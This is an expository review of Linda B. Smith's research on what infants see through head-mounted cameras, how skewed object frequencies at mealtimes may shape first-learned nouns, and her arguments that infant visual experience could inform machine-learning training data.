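# Linda B. Smith on what infants see and how they learn their first object names

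## How infants learn their first words: the problem before 2017

Linda B. Smith is a developmental psychologist at Indiana University. She studies what infants see in daily life, often with small cameras worn on their heads, and how those views help them learn the names of things. In *Real-world visual statistics and infants’ first-learned object names*, she, Clerkin, Hart and colleagues (2017) reported that a few objects dominate what infants see at mealtimes, and that the names of those objects are among the first that children learn. The finding bears on how a child who knows no words finds out what the first ones refer to, a question that psychologists had by then studied for thirty years without settling.

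An infant at breakfast sits in front of a bowl of oatmeal, a cup of milk and a spoon that has slipped under her bib. A table, a chair and a parent's shirt are also in view. When the parent asks where the spoon is, an adult listener would pick out the noun and look for the spoon, but the infant hears a stretch of sound that could refer to anything in sight, or to the colour of the cup, the handle of the spoon or the act of dropping it. Psychologists call this problem referential ambiguity.

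Two-year-olds handle this problem well. They use the speaker's social cues, rule out things whose names they already know, and draw on what they have learned about categories (kinds of object that share a common noun, such as "cup"). But they develop these skills while learning words, so the skills cannot explain how word learning starts.

One proposed answer gives up on settling the matter within a single scene. In cross-situational learning, the child works out what a word means by tracking which things are present each time she hears it. Suppose she hears "spoon" and "milk" with a spoon and some milk in front of her. Nothing tells her which is which. At the next meal she sees a spoon and a bib and hears "spoon". Later she sees milk and a bib and hears "milk". Her tally is now:

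| Word she hears | Times with spoon in view | Times with milk in view | Times with bib in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spoon" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "milk" | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each of the three scenes is ambiguous by itself, but the totals point to the right pairs.

Infants can do something like this in a laboratory. Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, tested 55 infants aged 12 and 14 months on six made-up words, such as "bosa" and "gasser", and six brightly coloured shapes. Each of 30 slides showed two shapes while a voice spoke two words, with no hint of which word went with which shape. Every correct pair came up ten times, and the training took less than four minutes. The infants then heard one word at a time with two shapes on the screen, and 46 of the 55 looked longer, on average, at the right one. At each age, the infants as a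 group looked reliably longer at the right shape for four of the six words. The result did not show how they had learned the pairs. They might have been strengthening many associations at once, as in the tally above, or testing one guess after another.

### The objection from real scenes

In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation* (2011), Medina, Snedeker and colleagues, including John Trueswell and Lila Gleitman, doubted that the tallying account would hold in everyday scenes, which are far more complex than two shapes on a white screen. They showed 37 adults forty-second films of parents talking to infants of 12 to 15 months. The films were silent except for a beep when the parent spoke a particular common word, which the adults had to guess. For 90% of the films, fewer than a third of the guesses were right, and for only 7% were at least half right. However, half of the words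 were verbs, which were the hardest to guess. For names of concrete objects, there was about one informative film for every five uninformative ones, which is still a low proportion but much higher than for the words overall.

Medina and colleagues tested the theory more directly in a second experiment. They showed 64 other adults five films for each word, replacing the beep with a nonsense word such as "vash" so that the adults could connect the films. If learners keep a tally, the order of the films should not affect their final guesses. But 37% of final guesses were right when the one informative film came first, compared with about 10% when it came third or last. Guesses did not improve over a series of uninformative films. The researchers concluded that learners form a single guess, keep it until a later scene contradicts it, and do not remember alternatives.

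Smith's group also documented some of the infants' own difficulties. Smith, Suanda and Yu (2014), in *The unrealized promise of infant statistical word–referent learning*, reviewed two experiments that kept the word-object counts of the 2008 study the same, or nearly so, and changed only the order of the slides. In one, a single object stayed in place for five slides while a new object appeared beside it each time. About half of the infants, who were 12 to 14 months old, looked only at the new objects, and those infants learned nothing. The other experiment varied the gaps between repetitions. Children learned word-object pairs at either short or long gaps at 20 months, but at 16 months they learned only the pairs that recurred on successive slides, whereas real words do not recur every few seconds.

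It is debatable how far the adults' failure applies to infants. Computer programs that tally words and objects do recover the right pairs from recordings of real parents and infants, so the scenes contain enough information for a powerful enough learner, though such programs may have little in common with an infant. The position of the camera also matters. *Contributions of head-mounted cameras to studying the visual environments of infants*, by Smith, Yu and colleagues, describes an experiment in which adults guessed the named object much better from the child's own view than from an observer's. Infants may never have seen some of the clutter that confused the adults. The memory problem is harder to answer, and the dispute continues. *Seeking Meaning*, a 2025 paper on how people learn verbs, still treats it as an open question whether laboratory findings carry over to the real world.

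### How early infants understand words

Some evidence suggests that infants start learning words remarkably early, despite the difficulty of learning from real scenes. In *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, Bergelson and Swingley (2012) showed 33 infants, each on a parent's lap, pairs of pictures, one of a food and one of a body part, while the parent named one of the two. They measured how much longer an infant looked at, for example, the banana on hearing "banana" than on hearing "hair". The difference was in the expected direction for 26 of the 33 infants. It was small, about seven percentage points of looking time on average, but the infants had not been taught any words in the laboratory, so they had learned whatever they knew at home. Bergelson and Swingley repeated the result with new words and with video clips in *Early word comprehension in infants*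 (2015).

Other studies have found weaker evidence. Kartushina and Mayor (2019), in *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?*, tested 50 infants in Oslo and found no evidence in their preregistered analyses that the infants understood the words. Unplanned analyses found some evidence at eight to nine months. They also suggested that infants in the American study might simply look at a familiar thing when they hear a familiar sound. Parents say "hair" to children about four times as often as "banana", for example. Across the eight picture pairs of the 2012 study, the effect was larger where the two words differed more in frequency (a correlation of 0.71, though eight pairs is very few). But frequency alone did not guide the older Norwegian infants, who seemed to need both a weak link between word and object and a difference in frequency. In Germany, Steil, Friedrich and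 Schild (2021), in *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations*, tested 42 infants between 6 and 14 months old. They also found no overall preference for the named picture, but the infants again did better where word frequencies differed.

So whether infants understand words at six months remains in doubt, and at eight or nine months their understanding seems real but fragile. Even that is well before they have a two-year-old's skills, so how they learn their first words remains a puzzle.

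Researchers rely on parents' reports to determine the order in which children learn particular words. The standard tool is the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory, a checklist on which parents mark the words their child understands or says. The infant form, for ages 8 to 16 months, lists nearly 400 words. Researchers use forms from many families to compute the share of children who know each word at each age. A word's age of acquisition is the age at which that share reaches 50%. Weaver and Saffran (2025), in *Interrogating Early Word Knowledge*, give some of these figures from Wordbank, a database of completed checklists. Parents report that 49% of children say "apple" at 18 months and 61% at 19 months, so its age of acquisition in speech is just after 18 months. Children understand the word earlier, and parents report that 82% already understand it at 18 months.

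Individual answers are the weak point of parent reports. A parent has to decide yes or no about a word the child may half know, often only from how the child behaves. Weaver and Saffran tested 52 infants of 18 to 20 months on eight words and found that parents' answers did not predict where the infants looked, although the two agreed better when parents felt sure. Random errors largely cancel out in a big sample, but a bias that most parents share would not. There may be such a bias, since parents in the 2012 study of 6- to 9-month-olds most often answered that their child knew none of the words on the list. The norms are probably a better guide to which words children learn first than to the month in which they learn them.

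### Seeing what the infant sees

The other half of the problem is what infants have in front of them, which Smith's group studied with head cameras. For *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life* (2015), Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith gave the parents of 22 infants, aged 1 to 11 months, a 22-gram camera fixed to a snug hat for the infant to wear. They asked the parents to record ordinary waking hours at home, without telling them that the study was about faces. Coders examined one frame for every five seconds of video, over 72,000 in all. Faces were in view for about 15 minutes of each recorded hour for the youngest infants and about 5 minutes for the oldest. At every age, a few people accounted for most of the faces in view.

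A head camera records the scene in front of the face but not gaze, so a spoon in the frame is one the infant could have looked at. Eyes and head mostly turn together, but the head turns less far than the eyes when the target is well off to the side. The lens used in the face study, and later at mealtimes, also covered only 69 degrees from left to right, so it missed the edges of an infant's visual field. In a smaller study that added eye trackers, Smith and colleagues found that over 80% of gaze fell within a central region covering 36% of the image. This supports counting what is in the frame, but those children were 13 to 24 months old, playing with toys at a table, and wore a camera with a wider lens.

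### Skewed counts and balanced collections

Counts of objects in such images can be distributed in very different ways. Suppose that, in 100 sightings of ten objects in a kitchen, the table accounts for 60, a cup for 20, a spoon for 8, two other objects for 4 and 3, and the remaining five for one each. The average is ten sightings per object, yet half of the objects appear only once. This is a right-skewed distribution, in which a few items occur very often and most occur rarely.

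A power law is a skewed distribution in which the share of items that occur *x* times is proportional to *x* raised to a fixed negative power. With a power of −2, if 400 objects appear once, then 100 appear twice, 25 appear four times, 4 appear ten times and one appears twenty times. Doubling the count always divides the number of objects by four. Very frequent objects are therefore rare but still occur, whereas extreme values almost never occur in a bell-shaped distribution, such as that of adult height. Real data often follow the law only above some minimum count.

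Clerkin and Smith (2022), in *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, point out that a child hears 20,000 words a day by some estimates, but a handful of words like "the" make up much of the total and any one object name is rare. Before 2017 researchers had found the same pattern for objects in large collections of photographed scenes. But adults had taken those photographs on purpose, and Clerkin and colleagues cautioned that the photographers' interests might have shaped what was in them.

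It was not obvious that seeing some objects much more often than others would help infants learn names. Medina and colleagues had suggested nearly the opposite, that people seldom talk about things that are always there, such as the ceiling, because their constant presence makes them less worth mentioning. An infant could therefore see an object all day without hearing its name.

The image collections that computer scientists built to train machines to recognize objects are different again, by design. The best known is ImageNet, which Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009. They took nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and used internet image searches to collect candidate pictures for each one. Paid workers online then checked whether each picture showed the object. The pictures were mostly photographs that adults had framed and chosen to put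 online, usually with the object large and easy to see. The builders wanted variety within each category, so a category such as "cup" contains many different cups and few repeated views of any one of them. They also wanted enough pictures in every category, and the version that most researchers came to use has between about 730 and 1,300 training photographs in each of its 1,000 categories.

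## The mealtime studies of 2017 and 2022: what infants see and what they hear named

Before 2017 nobody had counted how often different objects appear in infants' own views. Clerkin and colleagues did so with eight infants aged 8½ to 10½ months. Parents used a head camera to record whatever daily activities they chose, for about 4.4 hours per infant. The researchers picked out every stretch in which anyone ate, prepared food or cleaned up afterwards. They chose meals because infants have several a day, in many places. The 147 mealtimes came to 8.5 hours of video, and the infant sat in a high chair in only 16 of them. In the others the infant might be on the floor, in a restaurant or in someone's arms.

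The researchers took one image for every five seconds of video, 5,775 in all, and paid adults online to list the objects in them. Four adults saw each image, and each could name up to five objects. They used everyday nouns ("spoon" rather than "soup spoon"), left out body parts, gave priority to things in the foreground and listed each category only once per image. An object counted as present if any of the four adults listed it, so the counts reflect what adults noticed in the infant's view.

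The adults listed 745 categories of object. A typical image contained eight, so the scenes were as cluttered as critics of the tallying account had supposed. But seven categories appeared in more than 1,000 images each and together made up a third of all the objects reported, while over three quarters of the categories appeared in 25 images or fewer. The ten most frequent were tables, shirts, chairs, bowls, cups, bottles, food, windows, pants and spoons.

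Clerkin and colleagues also fitted a power law to the counts for categories that appeared at least 238 times. The exponent was 2.44, which means that doubling the count divides the number of categories by more than five. A statistical test showed no sign of a poor fit, but it could easily have missed one because so few categories are that frequent. The raw counts are clearly skewed whether or not they follow a power law.

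### Early words and frequent objects

The researchers sorted the categories into three lists to compare the counts with the order in which children learn words. First Nouns are object names on the parents' checklist for infants, and at least half of 16-month-olds understand them. Early Nouns are on the checklist for toddlers but not the one for infants, and at least half of 30-month-olds say them. Later Nouns are all the other names the adults supplied, such as "shelf" and "counter". By adults' own estimates, people learn these names at about age six on average.

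| List | Categories seen | Median share of images | Time in view over 60 days of meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Nouns | 133 | 0.47% | about 5 minutes |
| Early Nouns | 59 | 0.12% | just over 1 minute |
| Later Nouns | 553 | 0.07% | about 45 seconds |

The last column assumes five meals a day of 3.5 minutes each, the averages that Clerkin and colleagues give, which total 17.5 hours over 60 days. An object in 1,000 of the 5,775 images would be in view for about three hours. These times may be too low. When Clerkin and Smith later joined clips from the same recording session, the average mealtime lasted 11 minutes. Using that average would roughly triple all of the times but would not change the ratios between the lists.

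The 15 most frequent objects were all First Nouns. The comparison with Early Nouns is more informative because Early Nouns also name ordinary household things, such as trays, napkins and knives, but infants had these in view less often.

The way the researchers counted words may exaggerate the difference. They counted words with similar meanings separately, as the checklists do, so "couch" is a First Noun and "sofa" an Early Noun, while "cup" is a First Noun and "mug" a Later Noun. How often a word came up depended partly on which word adults prefer, and children probably hear the preferred word more often too. But adults' preferences between similar words could not explain why tables outnumber washing machines.

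### The Pervasiveness Hypothesis

Clerkin and colleagues proposed that objects constantly in view become familiar and so are the easiest to link to names. Their Pervasiveness Hypothesis draws on two earlier findings. Long experience with a category makes people better at recognizing its members in clutter, from odd angles or when something partly hides them. Infants in laboratory experiments also learn and remember an object's name better if they have seen the object before.

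If this is right, a mealtime scene is less ambiguous for an infant than for an adult. An infant who readily picks out the cup and the table, but barely notices the curtain or the jar, has fewer objects to consider when hearing a new word. The adults who guessed words from silent films for Medina and colleagues may have faced a harder task than infants do because they recognized everything on the screen.

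The hypothesis concerns the very start of word learning. By 16 to 18 months, toddlers often hold an object so close that it fills their view, and parents tend to name it at that moment. Younger infants cannot hold things steadily enough to create such views.

In 2017, the evidence for the hypothesis came from only eight infants and one kind of activity. The ages of acquisition came from other children, so the study could not show whether an infant who saw more bowls learned "bowl" sooner. A correlation between seeing and learning could also arise because parents talk more about common objects.

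Most First Nouns were also rare in the images. Half of the 133 that appeared were in about 27 images or fewer, and another 39 words on the list never appeared. Constant presence at meals might help explain the first dozen or so object names, but it cannot explain most of the names infants understand at 16 months. Some of the other objects may be common elsewhere, as toys are during play.

### Longer recordings from more homes

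BabyView, a growing collection of head-camera videos made in children's homes, now provides a much larger set of recordings. Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying infants’ everyday experiences with objects in a large corpus*, analysed 868 hours from 31 children aged 5 to 36 months. The camera captured more of the scene above and below the centre than earlier cameras had. Software identified objects in over three million frames, searching only for things named on the children's vocabulary checklists. When two of the researchers checked 100 frames by hand, about 71% of the software's detections were correct, and it had found about 81% of the objects present. That should be accurate enough to separate very common objects from rare ones, but not to rank the rare ones precisely.

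The counts were again extremely skewed, with chairs and toys very common and penguins and vitamins rare. The skew also appeared when the researchers looked separately at small objects, large objects and animals. So it is not limited to meals or to the eight infants of 2017. But the frequencies varied widely, which Yang and colleagues attribute to differences between homes, and changed as children grew older. A ranking that pools all the children may therefore not match what any one infant sees.

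The same group analyzed these recordings again in *Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view* (2026) and found the same skew. They also found that children often saw objects from unusual angles, partly hidden or in heavy clutter, so an infant may have a cup in view for hours but seldom see it clearly. Children saw many categories, especially animals, mostly as depictions.

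The link with word learning held up less well than the skew. In the 2025 analysis, children tended to say the names of frequently seen objects earlier. But once Yang and colleagues accounted for how often children hear each word and how concrete its meaning is, the estimated effect of visual frequency was almost exactly zero. The abstract of the 2026 paper does not report a result on age of acquisition.

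This is a serious problem for the Pervasiveness Hypothesis, but it does not refute it. Yang and colleagues used the age at which children say a word, but the hypothesis is about the first words they understand. They also pooled recordings up to the age of three, when the children had long known many of the words. A fairer test would count what infants see before they understand a word and then check when each infant learns it.

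For *Experience Shapes Early Noun Comprehension from 8-18 Months*, Zhu, Kalenkovich and colleagues (2025) recorded 44 infants at home every month and tested them every two months on words picked from their own recordings. At 12 and 14 months, but not at younger or older ages, infants better understood the words they had heard more often. They did no better with pictures of things from their own homes than with typical pictures of unfamiliar things. However, other infants did worse with those home pictures, which suggests that the pictures were harder to recognize and that familiarity may have made up for this. The study did not measure how long infants had seen each category.

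### What infants hear named

The 2017 study counted only what infants saw. For their 2022 paper, Clerkin and Smith also transcribed the speech around 14 infants, aged 7 to 11 months, at 87 mealtimes. They started with 89 categories that came up at least once in both the images and the speech, and whose names most children understand by 18 months. From these they took the 25 most often in view and the 25 most often named. Ten were in both groups, which left 40 to study.

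On average, an object appeared in 45% of the mealtimes, but someone said its name in only 7%. For the ten objects most often in view, the figures were 83% and 8%. Medina and colleagues had suspected that people seldom talk about things that are always there, and the mealtime data seem to support this.

The objects infants saw most often were not the ones people named most often. Across the 40 categories, the correlation between visual frequency and naming frequency was −0.25, which was not statistically reliable. The researchers' choice of categories may have lowered this figure, because they included objects that ranked high on either measure and left out those that ranked low on both.

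An earlier paper on the same 14 infants, Clerkin and Smith's *The everyday statistics of objects and their names* (2019), avoids this problem by including all 351 objects that someone named and that were in view at least once. It reports a reliable but very weak positive correlation of 0.17. Only one object was in the top ten both for being in view and for being named. Naming was also spread much more evenly, with 123 names making up 80% of the naming, while 37 objects made up 80% of everything in view.

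The 2019 data also partly support the rival explanation. On average, people said the names that children learn first more than twice as often as other object names. Early-learned words therefore stood out at these meals both in what infants saw and in what they heard, and the counts alone cannot separate the two influences.

When someone said one of the 40 names, the object appeared at some point in the same mealtime 74% of the time. Clerkin and Smith acknowledge that this measure is generous. In meals with both the name and the object, the object was in view for only about three minutes on average, and not necessarily when someone said its name. They justify the measure by arguing that an infant may keep an object in mind after it goes out of view.

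The 2019 paper used a stricter measure, requiring the object to be in view within a five-second interval around its name. 213 of the 351 objects never met this requirement. Among the rest, the object was in view for about 49% of mentions if its name was one children learn first, and 61% if it was not. Unusual things tend to be mentioned only when they are present. For example, someone said "fire extinguisher" once, when one was in view. So a high rate of matches does not by itself identify the words infants learn first.

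### A memory mechanism in two steps

Infants therefore have to learn object names from few examples, often separated by many meals. That is a long time for an infant to keep a tally, so Clerkin and Smith turned to research on memory for another possible explanation.

According to a standard theory, the hippocampus can store a single experience quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, builds lasting memories slowly from many repetitions. The hippocampus is still immature in infants. But later research found that the neocortex can also learn quickly, though only when the new information connects to a well-established memory that is active at the time.

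Clerkin and Smith suggest that infants start learning an object's name by forming a lasting memory of what the object looks like. In their account, an infant sees cups over many meals, usually without hearing the word. Then, at one meal, a parent says "cup" a few times. The cup on the table has already brought the memory of cups to mind, and the infant attaches the new word to that memory. The infant does not need to carry a record of possible pairings of words and objects from one meal to the next.

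The mealtime data fit this account reasonably well. In meals where an object appeared and was named, people said its name 3.4 times on average. For 23 of the 40 categories, people said the name four or more times in at least one such meal. Earlier experiments also support parts of the account. Infants who live with a dog are better at telling apart and grouping animals they have not seen before, and children over a year old learn an object's name faster if they already know the object by sight. But Clerkin and Smith did not test whether the infants learned any words, and they call for experiments and for computer models that make precise predictions.

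The account also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because it explains how a name might stick after a few mentions but not how the infant knows which object the name belongs to. At most meals the table, cup and spoon are all familiar and present, so memories of all three could be active when a parent says "cup".

In *Learning Object Names from Visual Pervasiveness*, Clerkin, Yu and Smith (2017) ran a simple simulation that drew words and objects at random according to their real frequencies, and the most frequent objects had an advantage. But a table that is nearly always in view is there when parents say almost any word, so an infant relying on frequency alone would link it to "spoon" about as strongly as to "table".

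Clerkin and Smith discuss an exception, the word "banana". At the 87 mealtimes, bananas were rarely in view, and people rarely said the word, even more rarely while a banana was in view. Yet Bergelson and Swingley found that infants under a year old look at a banana when they hear its name. Infants may need less visual experience than the other examples suggest. They may also learn the word away from meals, since the bananas at mealtimes were mostly mashed or in pieces, while the laboratory pictures showed whole ones. Clerkin and Smith favour a third explanation, that the memory need not be visual. Infants know the taste, smell and feel of banana well, and could attach both the name and the look of a whole banana to that memory.

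This is plausible, particularly for food, but it makes the theory harder to test. If infants can learn the name of a rarely seen object early because it tastes good, counts of what is in view no longer clearly predict which names they learn first. The evidence that infants know "banana" so early is also disputed, as the Norwegian study showed.

### How often speech matches the scene

An infant could still find the right object if people sometimes talk about what is plainly in front of her. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, estimated how often that happens in BabyView videos of 19 children. They used CLIP, a program trained on pictures and captions, to score how well each utterance fitted the images recorded while the person was speaking. About 12.6% of adult utterances fitted closely. The rate was roughly 16% in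 some families and 8% in others.

These low rates are a problem for any theory that requires infants to hear an object's name while looking at it. They are less of a problem for Clerkin and Smith, whose mechanism needs only a few good examples and can still work when an infant hears "cup" a moment after the cup has left view. Tan and colleagues did not measure matches over longer periods, but they expect that doing so would reveal more matches.

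Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, tested what a learner could get from this kind of input. They trained computer models to link words with images, using 2,441 hours of BabyView video from 48 children, then had them choose which of four photographs matched a word. The best model was right 81.6% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. Its visual system had already learned from about 1.7 billion internet images. Models whose visual systems had learned only from BabyView frames did far worse, though still better than chance.

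This supports Clerkin and Smith's idea that a learner needs to know what things look like before it can easily learn their names, but not the idea that everyday views are enough to provide that knowledge, at least for this kind of model.

The models learned most of what they knew about words from a small share of the speech. Only about 10% of utterances referred to something visible, according to an automatic rating, though a comparison with human ratings suggests that the true figure is nearer 16%. A model trained on only those utterances scored 88.8%, better than with the full recordings, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed them. Matching words with anything in view up to five seconds before or after them helped somewhat, mainly in models that already had good visual systems.

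The models improved steadily from the start, whereas children understand few of the tested words at their first birthday and then learn very quickly during their second year. The children's pattern could come from a long period of visual learning followed by rapid naming, or from improvements in memory, attention or the ability to tell what other people mean. Frank and colleagues could only speculate about which of these matter.

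## Smith's argument about machine training data, 2017 to 2024

Smith's argument about machines starts from how quickly children learn names around their second birthday. In *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (2017), Smith and Slone describe a two-year-old who sees a tractor for the first time, a green John Deere working in a field, and hears its name. From then on the child will recognize red tractors, antique tractors and ride-on mowers as tractors, but not backhoes or trucks. The image-recognition programs of 2017 needed many examples of each new category. Smith and Slone asked whether toddlers need fewer partly because of what they see.

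Smith and Slone argue that children learn the shape bias, the tendency to extend a name to things of the same shape, whatever their colour or size. It appears after children have slowly learned the names of perhaps 50 to 150 categories, at about the time their vocabulary starts to grow quickly. When children of about a year and a half played intensively with objects grouped by shape, the bias appeared early and their vocabularies grew faster. Such training can bring the bias forward by six to ten months, according to *What Do Babies Have That Computers Don't?*, the Association for Psychological Science's report on an award address Smith gave in 2018.

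Smith and Slone reason that any learner depends on its data as well as its algorithm. Toddlers learn well from everyday experience, so their minds must be able to use whatever regularities it contains. One of these is skew, meaning that infants see a few things very often and most things rarely. Smith and Slone suggest that this lets an infant learn a few objects completely. A sippy cup looks different from above, from the side and behind a bowl, and an infant who sees it for hours can learn what stays the same. Other solid objects change in appearance in similar ways as they turn or move away, so some of this knowledge may carry over to objects the infant has never seen. A child who watches a tractor moving in a field also gets more than a single picture, because the child sees it from many angles.

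Most of the argument depends on that step from familiar objects to new ones, which is also the hardest part to check. The mealtime counts show which objects infants see often, but not what infants learn from seeing them.

### Evidence from faces, chicks and toys

In head-camera images from the first year, the three people an infant saw most accounted for about 80% of all the faces. Infants still learn to tell faces apart in general, but what they learn carries over best to faces like those they have seen. By three months, infants are biased towards faces that resemble their caregivers' in race and gender, as Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues (2018) note in *The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning*.

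The evidence for learning from a single object comes from chicks. Justin Wood and colleagues raised newly hatched chicks in controlled surroundings where they saw one object moving and rotating. The chicks later recognized that object from angles they had never seen, and Smith and Slone report that the skill extended to other objects. The skill developed only if the object's appearance changed slowly and smoothly, as a real object's does. Smith and Slone take the experiments to show that long experience of one object contains enough information for a suitable learner, though they do not treat chicks as a model of the human brain.

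Smith and Slone also cite a machine-learning experiment. In *An Egocentric Perspective on Active Vision and Visual Object Learning in Toddlers*, Bambach, Crandall and colleagues (2017) used head cameras to record ten toddlers and their parents playing with 24 toys for about eight minutes per pair. They trained identical neural networks on 957 frames from either the toddlers' cameras or the parents', and tested the networks on clean close-up photographs of the same toys. When the training labels named the largest toys in each frame, the best accuracy was 36% for the toddlers' views and 13% for the parents', compared with about 4% for guessing.

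The toddlers' views were better mainly because the toys looked bigger. The largest toy in a frame filled 15.6% of the toddler's view on average, but only 7.1% of the parent's, because toddlers have short arms and lean in to look at what they are holding. The result suggests that large, clear views help, but it has little to do with skew, since both groups played with the same 24 toys. The study also did not test generalization to new instances. The networks had already learned from ImageNet, so the toddlers' views added to a large, varied collection rather than replacing it.

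A larger study, *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning* (2018), came closer to Smith's idea. Bambach and colleagues recorded 26 pairs with eye trackers, and the toddlers' views again trained better networks. The researchers then made three equally large training sets from the toddlers' images. One had very similar views of each toy, one had very different views, and one was a random sample with a mixture of both. The varied set beat the similar one, but the mixture beat both, which suggests that some repetition is useful. However, this repetition was among views of the same toy. Some toys drew up to about four times as many looks as others, and the researchers weighted the training to cancel out this imbalance, thereby removing the skew across objects that Smith and Slone had emphasized.

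### Few objects but many images

Smith and Slone disagree with the common claim that infants learn from little data. They write that "the data are massive" about things like a mother's face or a sippy cup, but that the number of different instances is small. Smith and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an infant has faces in view for about 270 hours in the first three months, and that most of those faces belong to two or three people.

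*Incorporating simulated spatial context information improves the effectiveness of contrastive learning models* estimates that children fix their gaze about 90 million times by the age of two. That is roughly 70 times the number of training photographs in the usual version of ImageNet, but far fewer than the hundreds of millions or billions in the largest collections. Many of the child's looks are at the same few things, while ImageNet's photographs mostly show different things.

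Children do learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Michael Frank, a Stanford psychologist whose group later trained word-learning models on BabyView, estimated that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, while the newest language models were training on 10 trillion or more. He gave these figures in 2024 on the Santa Fe Institute's podcast *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 4*, on which Smith also appeared.

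### Developmental order and self-generated input

Smith also stresses the order of infants' experiences. As close faces become rarer during the first year, infants increasingly see hands, usually holding or moving something. Smith and Slone think this order may matter because the visual system works in layers, and everything a person sees passes through the same early layers. Months of seeing close faces would tune these early layers before the child starts learning about objects.

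Smith and Slone support this with studies of people born with cataracts that surgeons removed at two to six months of age. Most of these people's visual abilities caught up, but as adults they were still worse at recognizing faces from the overall arrangement of features. Smith and Slone suspect the reason is that they missed the period when infants see faces up close. But they also missed nearly everything else in those months, so the deficit does not show that they needed to see faces in particular.

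The order of training examples also matters from one moment to the next. In *Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), Liu, Humayun, Smith and colleagues tested an algorithm that picks training examples to teach another program quickly. When given head-camera frames of children playing with toys, the algorithm chose sequences in which the object changed smoothly, much as in an infant's view.

In Smith's account, children also create much of their own input. A toddler who picks up a toy decides how close it is, which side faces her and when it turns. In one study that Smith and Slone describe, toddlers whose views of toys varied more at 15 months knew more object names at 21 months, though a child who handles toys more skilfully might also be ahead in language for other reasons. Despite this variety, toddlers show themselves a narrow selection of an object's possible views, in which its longest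 axis takes only certain positions, according to *Visual Sensitivities in Toddlers’ Hands Provide a Foundation for Shape Perception*.

Developers could use any of these properties without the others. They could train a program on balanced categories in developmental order, or on skewed categories in random order. Training on an infant's recordings provides the skew and can preserve the order, but the program cannot turn the cup over to see the other side.

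### Talks and commentaries from 2018 to 2024

The 2018 paper made order its main theme. The "curriculum" of its title starts with slow learning about a few pervasive objects before the first birthday, followed by the toddler's close-up views of things she is holding, which parents often name. Smith and colleagues also set out three ways in which skew might help:

- **Consistency:** infants ignore the rare objects, which leaves them with a small and stable set to learn.
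- **Bootstrapping:** familiar objects make rare ones easier to pick out, as when an unknown jar partly hides a known cup.
- **Desirable difficulties:** the rare objects prevent mistaken shortcuts. If all of a toddler's cups are green, other green things show her that colour does not make something a cup.

If infants ignore rare objects, removing those objects from the training data should not harm learning, but under the other two hypotheses it should make learning worse. Smith and colleagues listed how to test such ideas by experiment as an open question.

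Smith sounded surer in the award address that year than she had in the 2017 essay. The Association for Psychological Science reports that she was confident machines might become one-shot learners, able to learn a category from one example, if developers simply fed them infant head-camera images. In the essay, she and Slone wrote that there was no guarantee their ideas would lead to algorithms that could win the competitions of the time, and promised only new principles of learning.

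Smith then turned to single events. In *Episodes of experience and generative intelligence*, Smith and Karmazyn-Raz (2022) describe a one-year-old who saw cup-shaped shoes on a toy elephant and later put real cups on his own feet. They argue that researchers should study "individual trees not forests", meaning single episodes in detail instead of huge numbers of examples. They concede that neither experiments nor computer models have yet settled these ideas.

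In December 2023 Smith presented the argument at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in a talk on why young humans are "much smarter than current AI". According to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024), she gave three principles: the learner controls the input, the data come in a constrained order, and experience comes in connected episodes. She also discussed the mealtime data, but skew was not one of the three principles. In AIhub's summary, a child needs only one episode in which someone names a pizza to know for life what a pizza is. That claim goes well beyond the mealtime study, which did not test whether infants learned any words.

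A few months later, Smith wrote a commentary in *Nature*, *Can lessons from infants solve the problems of data-greedy AI?* (2024), about a model that Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University had trained on one child's recordings. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* reports that the model learned from 61 hours of video and transcribed speech, recorded when the child, Sam, was between 6 and 25 months old. Given a word and four images, the model picked the matching image about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could also identify many objects in pictures that weren't from Sam's recordings.

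In the commentary, Smith took the result as a sign of the power of combining words with images, and of "potentially exploitable statistics of real-life experience". But she told Scientific American that this "elegant demonstration" was not sufficient evidence of how children learn. The model's errors support her caution, since it did very well on "sand" and "car" but no better than chance on "hand" and "room". Toddlers see hands and rooms much of the time, so under the Pervasiveness Hypothesis their names should be among the easier ones to learn. But constant presence may make a name harder to learn for a model that only matches words with images, because the object, like the table, is in view whatever parents say.

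On the Santa Fe Institute podcast, Smith said that evolution had "curated" children's training data, and asked of AI developers' methods, "Would you educate your kid by scraping off the web?" She called the data the biggest failing of current AI. As her main evidence, she described training networks on 400 million images from infants' head cameras, arranged in order from birth to 12 months, in reverse order, or at random. The networks that saw the images in developmental order later learned names for objects and actions better. Because every network saw the same images, the comparison isolates the effect of order but cannot show whether skew helps.

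On the same programme, Frank was more doubtful. His group had found that models trained on children's videos did not improve much with more data. He gave the example of a model that learns from a home with only one dog and then fails to recognize other dogs. This is a direct problem for the claim that learning a few things well prepares a learner for everything else. Frank suggested that children might succeed because they have bodies, because other people teach them, or because they start with some built-in concepts.

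### Inborn biases as a rival explanation

Some evidence points to built-in biases about shape. In *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model*, researchers showed infants one new object until they were used to it, then tested their responses to others. The infants grouped objects by their "skeleton", roughly the lines of a stick figure drawn inside the shape, at an age when they had little experience of objects or language. The researchers could not tell whether the infants had learned a category or only noticed a resemblance. Either way, the infants were already attending to a feature that is very useful for recognizing a second tractor.

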